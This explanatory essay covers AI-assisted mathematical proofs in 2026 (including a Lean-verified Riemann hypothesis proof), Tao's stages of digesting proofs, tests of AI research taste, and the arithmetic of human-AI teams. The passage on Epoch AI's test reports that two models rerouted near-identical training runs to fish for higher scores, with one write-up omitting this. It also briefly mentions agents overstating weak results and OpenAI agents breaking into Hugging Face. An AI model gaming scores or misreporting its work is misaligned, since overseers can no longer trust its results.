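The cases below all rely on Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models write proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from axioms or earlier results. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

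Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the famous problem. Somebody has to compare the two and check that the code contains no extra assumptions.

### Two thirds of the zeros

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

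In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, who works at the AI company Anthropic and is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner asked again, and over a day and a half Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each did part of the work. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

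Every record since 1974 had come from one method. Claude used a different one, which the mathematician Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973. Montgomery showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they count only once. One side of his calculation concerns primes and the other concerns zeros. Later mathematicians proved that the prime side holds without the hypothesis, but the zero side still needed it because zeros off the line can contribute negative terms to the sum. Two of these mathematicians, Goldston and Suriajaya, had isolated this obstacle and asked in print what would follow if it were removed.

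*More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (2026), which lists Claude as its author, removes the obstacle with linear algebra. Take N zeros and put their contributions into a matrix, a square table of numbers. Split the matrix into a part P from the zeros on the line and a part Q from the zeros off it. The rank of P, roughly the number of independent directions in it, can't exceed s, the number of distinct zeros on the line. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair gives Q at most one positive direction. The prime side supplies the overall size of the matrix. An inequality that connects these quantities then gives, apart from an error that becomes negligible,

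s ≥ (2 − 1/λ − λ/3) N

Here λ, which can be at most 1, sets how many primes the calculation uses. At λ = 1 the bracket is 2/3, and a better choice of test functions raises it to 0.6725.

Montgomery had already obtained the figure 2/3 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Claude found a way to reach it without that assumption, which specialists working on exactly that question hadn't found. But those specialists had supplied the question, the method and the whole prime side of the argument, so Claude's idea was the missing step in a human programme. The paper also shows that the same kind of argument can't get beyond about 68% for simple zeros.

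Other copies of Claude checked the proof by looking for counterexamples and proving the result again from scratch. Claude and a staff member also wrote the proof in Lean. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the result and wrote a shorter account for experts. Two outside specialists, including Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude had recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

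### Fluids that break down

Human ideas played a larger part when Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working outside his job at Anthropic, studied the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which include a fluid's internal friction, this question is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. One accepted version of the problem lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid.

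On 8 September 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced that blow-up can happen under a smooth force in the Euler equations, which omit friction, and in two related systems. Buckmaster says the basic idea came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, not from himself or a language model. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups with rough forces, and Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to extend that programme to smooth forces, with a great deal of help from several models. Progress was slow for most of a year. The main results came on 15 August, and the pair verified them in Lean a week later.

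Buckmaster was unhappy with the writing. He called the first machine-generated proof the most horrendous he had ever read, and he apologised for publishing papers still much closer to model output than to a person's work. He would have preferred to spend weeks making them readable, but the pair hurried because of rumours and competition.

The competitor, OpenAI, announced a solution of the forced Navier–Stokes problem hours later. It had formalised its result in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). It is less clear how much its staff contributed. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI first spoke of very little human input, and it later emerged that a team had tried several approaches and started the model on easier problems. He hadn't seen the proof when he wrote this, and the two sides have fallen out. One of the OpenAI researchers involved called Buckmaster's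 allegations about pressure over authorship "false and inflammatory", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with opening the route through a smooth force.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper.

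In the note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the pair work on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and that he guided them to the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969, according to Hindustan Times. He was working on a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which behave much like the whole numbers but are easier to handle. His method uses an object that vanishes many times over at the same point, and detecting this takes calculus. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of calculus, so the new argument uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To study a sum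 over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected that line to astonish other mathematicians.

He also concedes in his footnotes that he isn't yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and he warns that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits to limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, one of the main subjects involved. His timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants, so another company's model may have supplied one of the starting ideas.

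All of this comes from one man, who works for the company that makes Claude, which went public that same week. But mathematicians are reluctant to admit that they can't follow their own proof, which gives his account some credibility.

In August, Claude worked on the same hypothesis with a partner who gave encouragement but no mathematics, and it failed. It succeeded in November, when Alpöge chose the line of attack. This is only weak evidence that Alpöge's ideas mattered, because the November model may have been better, it had at least one new result to build on, and the work had gone on for weeks instead of days. A proper test would give the November model the same starting material without Alpöge.

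The checking took a day. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof of the original hypothesis were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement. The two groups ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. They also exported the proof to an inert file so malicious code in the original could not interfere. Two further tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People designed and ran these checks, but nobody had read the proof.

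| Case | Who chose the problem | Who found the key idea | Who or what checked it | Who explained it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeta zeros, August | Sumner asked for the full hypothesis, and Claude reached a related result | Claude, within a programme begun by Montgomery | Copies of Claude, Lean, four mathematicians | Claude, then Alpöge and Furman |
| Forced Euler equations, September | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the approach, models for much of the proof | Lean | Buckmaster and Alpöge, largely from machine drafts |
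| Riemann hypothesis, November | Riemann in 1859, then Alpöge | Alpöge for the direction, Claude for the decisive steps | Lean and independent checkers | Several mathematicians using AI, still unfinished |

In every case in this table, a model found something that the specialists had not, which contradicts the claim that people are better at ideas. The fluid case is good evidence for the weaker claim that people have some ideas the machine would miss, and the Riemann case plausibly supports it too. People also chose every problem, but most were already famous, so the choice took little judgement. These cases don't show whether machines can pick good new questions.

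### Tao's five stages

Tao wrote his essay before the Riemann proof, from a lecture he gave in July 2026 at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He asks readers to suppose that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and then asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. "Solve as many as possible" turns out to be a bad answer. It rewards wrong proofs, so he adds checking. It then rewards correct proofs that nobody understands, so he adds explanation, and he continues until he has five stages:

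1. Generation: somebody finds a proof.
2. Verification: somebody checks that it is correct.
3. Exposition: somebody writes it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Publication: editors and referees accept it, and other mathematicians absorb it into their own work.
5. Canonicalization: the field restates the result in its natural generality, finds the right proof in place of the first one, and puts it into the textbooks.

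The first two stages are about proving a result and the other three are about digesting it. Mathematicians have given most of the credit for proving, which worked well enough while proofs were scarce and finding one usually taught people something. Tao expects proofs to become abundant and a backlog to form at each later stage. There are already signs of this. In the autumn OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with results from an internal model, and has since retracted some because of mistakes. A mathematician with 45 years' experience writes in Nautilus that most of the papers are impossible for a human mathematician to understand.

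Tao gives different reasons for thinking that people will remain necessary at each of the later stages. On exposition, he complains that AI text currently tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones, and often doesn't relate a result to earlier work. He expects it to improve, but he also thinks it can become too smooth. When a human author finds a step hard, the writing usually shows it, through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

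On publication, his reason is that other mathematicians have to decide that a result is worth absorbing, and authors and their tools don't control that decision. AI can filter out bad submissions, but he doesn't believe journals can do without human referees. Authors can help readers by describing their false starts, whereas commercial models don't show clearly how they reached an answer. Canonicalization needs broad agreement across a field, and he considers it the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one AI tools can speed up least. He adds that the models also learned from the theories people have digested over centuries.

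He proposes a practical rule that authors shouldn't publish a result, even a computer-verified one, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By that rule, Alpöge's proof was not ready for publication in November. Alpöge seems to agree, since he says he intends to understand the argument and write it properly.

Tao's judgement of what machines can't do warrants some caution. Thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement, he was quoted as saying that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050". His essay assumes that machines will become good at proving, so it doesn't depend on that forecast, but it does depend on his view of digestion, which the Riemann proof tested almost at once.

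### Digesting the Riemann proof

Alpöge's code was extremely hard to understand. *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome, describes more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained comments. Just 6.6% of the code went into the final argument. The rest built supporting tools, many of them well-established theories missing from Lean's library, so the total of 17 million lines overstates how much was new. Alpöge had also written that a full text would run to more than 250,000 pages, but he later said this figure was a joke.

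Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use, but this removed only about 8%. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewrite of about 300,000 lines with a reading guide, and a compact version of about 76,000. They unfolded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for shortcuts between parts that had been in separate files, and packed it up again. Some sections needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the people gave direction and suggestions. At that point no mathematician had read the new version through either.

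Readable accounts followed quickly, most with the same division of labour. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude and two other AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that identifies the steps it still takes on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the lines of code.

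These accounts do explain part of the proof. Rubinstein breaks the core argument into 15 steps, and *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, describes one of the central ideas. The proof constructs objects that are divisible by very large numbers but also limited in size. These properties conflict, because a whole number divisible by a million must be zero or at least a million. The estimates behind the exponent 1/2 in the hypothesis come from this conflict. A general reader can follow that much, which is more than anyone could have learned from the original code.

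Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long championed Lean, said a few days after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page account was incomplete, since several intermediate results still lacked a proof that researchers could readily follow, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an article on the site Techno-Science. At the end of November, no independent reviewer had read any of the long accounts in full. So it is too early to say that AI can explain the proof to mathematicians, though it can produce a draft explanation within days, which nobody could have done by hand.

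Part of the difficulty may come from how models build arguments. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without seeing the original proofs, then compared which earlier results each proof cited. On a scale where 1 means identical citations, different runs of the same model scored about 0.68 against each other and about 0.37 against the human text. Around 40% of the models' citations went to definitions, postulates and other foundations, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The researchers describe this as building from the ground up, whereas a person would cite a later, more established theorem.

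The finding partly supports Tao's complaint about trivial steps. About two thirds of the proofs by the model the study examined most followed essentially the human route, with more or less detail spelled out. Euclid often leaves a postulate unstated because the reader knows it. The study also measured citations, not whether anyone found the proofs harder to learn from.

Mathematicians are also using machines to referee proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, was in circulation. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument rested on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. They finished within days, and few journals could even have found referees for the job. Tao's point about acceptance still stands, since somebody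 has to decide which results deserve attention. But much of a referee's work is looking for errors, and here people and machines together did that faster than referees normally do alone.

At least the technical part of canonicalization has started. Tao uses the word partly to mean restating a result in greater generality, and within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to broad families of number systems, though its version still assumes three published theorems. Sernau rewrote the first proof to find a better one. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument massively, and he suspects the real lesson is that the right concepts are missing. If so, the most valuable work left is inventing them, and none of these projects has shown whether people or machines will do it.

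Some of Tao's reasons are holding up better than others. The evidence has begun to turn against those that rely on machines writing or checking badly, although a mathematician directed most of the examples in which machines did well. His stronger reason is that digestion means people coming to understand something. He quotes the mathematician William Thurston, for whom success in the subject depended on "whether what we do enables people to understand". If that is the goal, mathematicians can't be automated out of it, because they must understand and accept the results. But the argument leaves open how much of the explaining they will do. It also assumes that understanding is worth the effort once a result is certain, which is a question about values.

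The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the $1 million prize. The Lean checkers have settled whether the theorem is true, but the institute still has to decide what the prize was meant to reward. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

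## Choosing the question and judging the idea

The AI proofs of 2026 mostly started with famous problems, but in most research somebody has to decide which question deserves months of work and which of several plans for answering it looks best. Many people hope that humans will keep this job after machines take over the execution. AI researchers call the skill it needs "research taste".

Taste in research involves thinking of ideas, choosing among them before anyone knows which will work, and recognising afterwards which results matter. A person or a machine may be much better at one of these than another. In 2026 several groups tested AI models on these abilities, mostly in AI research, where a model can run the experiments as well as propose them.

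### When there is a score to beat

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten unwanted behaviours of small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each behaviour, they picked three to five benchmarks and measured how far a training method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Raising a score from 60 to 80 out of 100, for example, would close half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so it dropped to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. They excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

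Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each habit for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, and it could see what the other four had tried. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten habits, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the human ideas and scored them the same way.

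The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven habits, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck could have inflated it. On three of the habits, no human idea improved the benchmarks without harming the model's general abilities, though a second try might have fixed some of these failures.

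A further experiment bears more directly on who should set the direction. In 30 runs, the researchers gave the agents a human idea to implement first and then improve or drop. In another 30, the agents chose their own starting point. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so a human's choice of direction added nothing measurable. But the agents in both sets had read the same literature and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known approach.

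*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was a fairer contest because its human experts could learn from each result. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems typical of AI development, such as choosing the data to train a model on. A person or a model acted as the researcher and described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent ran them, so programming skill didn't count. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU). At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and their best attempt became the standard.

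They measured taste as a compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took ten, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The problems were small and easy to score, but the result is strong evidence that people can't count on remaining the ones who design experiments.

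Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by novelty. It found none with a component that was new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined published techniques. The experts hadn't invented anything either, so these results don't show a gap for people to fill. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned versions of known recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. Forty hours may be too short to invent something new.

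The experts were still better at deciding which results mattered. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models also did worse when the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be chance. The experts always had a score, so they might also have done worse without one.

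### Asking for a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that was meant to require more than recombining old techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That technique came from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

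On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it also made training much slower. At similar training times it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Their transcripts show that they knew the reruns would have this effect, and Fable 5 called its own "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result by hand to discover this, so even with a clear score, somebody had to judge what it meant.

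It is a little surprising that models could beat experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's problems but do so badly here. This may be partly because Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models Epoch tested. The task was also different, since a good combination of published techniques was enough to win on Jaffe and Sherburn's problems. Epoch also set a higher bar by comparing the models with one successful human paper rather than with a typical researcher given the same 3,000 hours. Plenty of human researchers would presumably miss that bar too.

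The test doesn't support a neat split between human ideas and machine execution either. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, but having the right idea wasn't enough for them. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human technique, without mentioning it, and still fell short. Fable 5.1 tried to build the technique but gave up after several bad experiments.

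### Research without a score

Much research has no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent with six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the resulting papers as they would any submission, and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

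The agents did all the engineering without help. They also understood the questions and proposed directions close to the ones the human researchers had taken. They had more trouble judging whether an idea had been tested fairly than coming up with ideas. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had hand-picked or generated, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

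The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. So AI models could tell that the research was poor, at least when asked to criticise a draft, but the agents didn't use that criticism to make a better plan.

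Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own approach to the same question and may have preferred it. But both papers also broke the conference's technical rules, which is not a matter of preference. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared again.

The agents in these two projects ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that outdid the ideas of 28 researchers on the alignment benchmarks. The setups differed in many ways, but the most obvious difference is that the benchmark agents got a score after every attempt. An agent that gets scores can do well even with mediocre judgement, because it can try 150 things and keep the best, while an agent that doesn't has to judge for itself which attempt was best.

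People set the question in all of these tests, but in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a 2026 experiment, a coding agent found its own questions and wrote five papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and low on novelty. Nobody checked those ratings against human decisions. In development runs, the one or two sentences people wrote to set the area had a large effect on the kind of research the agent did.

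In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in those areas in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. That difference alone doesn't show that the proposals were worse, but experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success, and the ones whose ideas no human paper shared did worst.

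This is some of the stronger evidence that people still have better ideas than AI, but the human ideas all come from published work, so those that failed along the way are missing. The AI proposals were not filtered in this way.

### Choosing between proposals

If models can produce thousands of proposals, the scarce skill may be picking the good ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this on AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

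Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Among judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only such confident judgements, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

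The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The other models did no better than chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that stuck to it most closely, despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so ability at other work doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

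The scores of 77% for people and 60% for the best model measure agreement with experts, because the right answer in this test is whatever one confident researcher preferred. A model would lose marks for correctly predicting that a fashionable technique would fail. The 77% also comes from pairs that the researchers had selected for being clear-cut. Across the full range of proposals, experts barely agreed with one another.

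In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and experiments could in principle settle those. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Experiments can't settle these disagreements because they are partly about what counts as a good outcome.

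To find out who is right, someone would have to carry out the proposals. Baig and colleagues started from human proposals that were each meant to take one or two people four months. If the 50 proposals in the final test are similar in size, carrying them all out would take one person 17 to 33 years. Agents could do some of the work, but the rejected papers suggest that they might not test each idea fairly.

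Poor agreement among experts also weakens the case for relying on them as a safeguard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and are hard to supervise. Even if everyone acts in good faith, agents could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking it notice. A person who chooses between such results is still making the decision, but it may be little better than a guess.

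### Who sets the direction

People are already making a shrinking share of the choices. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people there make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, and that Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts of approach. Anthropic is describing its own product, and it is hard to know what it counted as a decision.

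Even if the figure is right, a small share of the decisions can include the most important ones. In the alignment experiment, the researchers chose ten bad habits and a few dozen benchmarks, and the agents produced 1,601 methods. The researchers made only a few per cent of the choices, but theirs determined what the agents would treat as success. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

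People can also change their minds about what is worth doing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly through new hiring, and that growth sped up after the company responded to the break-in. An agent might well have recommended the same change if asked, but none of these tests covers that kind of choice. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems worth solving as part of research taste, but did not measure it.

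## When a team can beat its better member

Research ideas are hard to score, but many professional judgements have an answer that someone can eventually check. For these, simple arithmetic shows when adding a person can improve on what the AI would achieve alone, and by how much.

### The ceiling

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same question and the team adopts one of the two answers. If both are wrong, so is the team. The most it can achieve is therefore

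best team accuracy = share the AI gets right + share the AI gets wrong and the person gets right

The team can improve on the AI only through the last term. Even a brilliant radiologist adds nothing if they miss the same cancers as the software, but a mediocre one might help by catching a few that it misses.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a team that only chooses between its members' answers can't have a smaller error on any case than the member with the smallest error on that case. This holds for any number of members and any way of scoring errors, because the team's error on each case is one of its members' errors. Ferrario's standard for success is beating this limit, so a team that only chooses between answers never meets it. The usual definition of synergy is easier to meet, because the team only has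 to beat the member that is best on average.

A team can do more than choose between its members' answers. If a person values a house at $90,000, an AI values it at $110,000 and it sells for $100,000, their average beats both. Averaging can't beat the better member when the two give probabilities on a yes-or-no question. The truth is then 0 or 1, and Ferrario shows that the average, which lies between the two probabilities, is never closer to it than the better one. But members who share their evidence as well as their answers may still discover that both were wrong.

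*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score a human-AI team could reach with current models on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three paid raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The raters were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7%, so a team that picked the right answer whenever either had it would reach 78.0%. That is well above either score alone, but the study deliberately excluded datasets on which AI models scored 70% or more in screening.

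### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose a person gets 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and their errors are independent of the AI's, so that a case the AI gets wrong is no harder for them than any other.

| Out of 1,000 cases | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 680 | 792 |
| Only the person right | 120 | 8 |
| Only the AI right | 170 | 198 |
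| Both wrong | 30 | 2 |
| Ceiling for the team | 97% | 99.8% |
| Disagreements in which the person is right | 41% | 4% |

Multiplication gives the counts. With the AI at 85%, for example, the person alone is right in 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of cases.

In both columns, a person who knows only that they disagree with the AI should defer to it. Overriding helps only if something distinguishes the cases in which the person is right, such as a feeling of certainty. With the AI at 85% accuracy, that feeling has to be more than 170/120, or about 1.4, times as common when the person is right as when the person is wrong. An experienced doctor may well manage that. With the AI at 99%, the figure is about 25, which probably takes definite knowledge that the AI lacks.

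The American psychologist Paul Meehl discussed such knowledge in a 1954 book comparing clinicians with statistical formulas. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Researchers still call these "broken-leg" cases. However, people also see exceptions where there are none. With the 99% AI, they see 8 real exceptions and 198 imaginary ones in every 1,000 cases.

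### Eight possible outcomes

Researchers count how often people are right to override an AI by recording whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. They write 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in that order, which gives one of eight three-digit codes called reliance patterns. In the pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their answer.

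Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, counted the patterns in seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one study radiologists read knee MRI scans, and in another endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal video |
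| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111 | Both right, decision right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Both right, decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | Person right and held firm | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | Person right but followed the AI | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | Person wrong and followed the AI | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | Person wrong but held firm | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | Both wrong, decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Both wrong, decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

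Human correction holds when final decisions that follow the person against the AI are right more often than wrong (in the table, 101 outnumbers 010). Algorithmic correction holds when final decisions that follow the AI against the person are right more often than wrong (011 outnumbers 100).

Campagner and colleagues prove that a team which never overturns an answer its members agree on achieves synergy if, and only if, it has both human and algorithmic correction. The proof is short. The team and the AI score the same on every pattern whose last two digits match, so only four patterns can separate them:

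team − AI = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

Patterns 001 and 110 never occur, because by assumption the team never overturns an agreed answer. The team's lead over the AI is therefore 101 − 010, which is positive exactly when human correction holds. Its lead over the person is 011 − 100, which is positive exactly when algorithmic correction holds. If the AI is the better member, human correction is enough by itself, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

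In the knee study, radiologists kept their answer against the AI 440 times and were wrong 238 times. They also changed 12 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, 11 of them wrongly. The formula gives (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46, so the team got 46 fewer decisions right than the AI would have alone. The team scored 77% and the AI 80%. The endoscopists kept their answer against the AI 1,205 times and were right 954 times. They gave way to the AI 1,367 times and were right to do so 827 times. The team scored 80%, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI.

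The theorem does little more than count cases, and nobody can count the patterns until the true answers are known. Ferrario and colleagues make the same point about synergy in general: it describes past cases, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI on today's patient. The counts still help to identify what went wrong. The knee radiologists followed the AI into error only 21 times, so warning them against blind trust would have made things worse.

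### Seven studies and the dominance trap

The table below shows the results of all seven studies, ordered by how far the AI was ahead of the clinicians. The last two columns come from the pattern counts.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | Clinician right, all disagreements | Clinician right, when holding firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 32% | 41% |
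| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 44% | 46% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 43% | 49% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 59% |
| Colorectal video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 79% |

The teams beat both members only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were at least as good as the AI. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern the "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can prevent synergy by making people less willing to correct it.

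The counts don't really support that explanation. Clinicians held firm in 68% to 87% of disagreements in the four failures, compared with 47% to 73% in the three successes. If anything, the clinicians in the failures were too willing to override an AI that was usually right. A simpler explanation is that when the AI is stronger, the person is right in fewer disagreements, so careless overriding does more harm.

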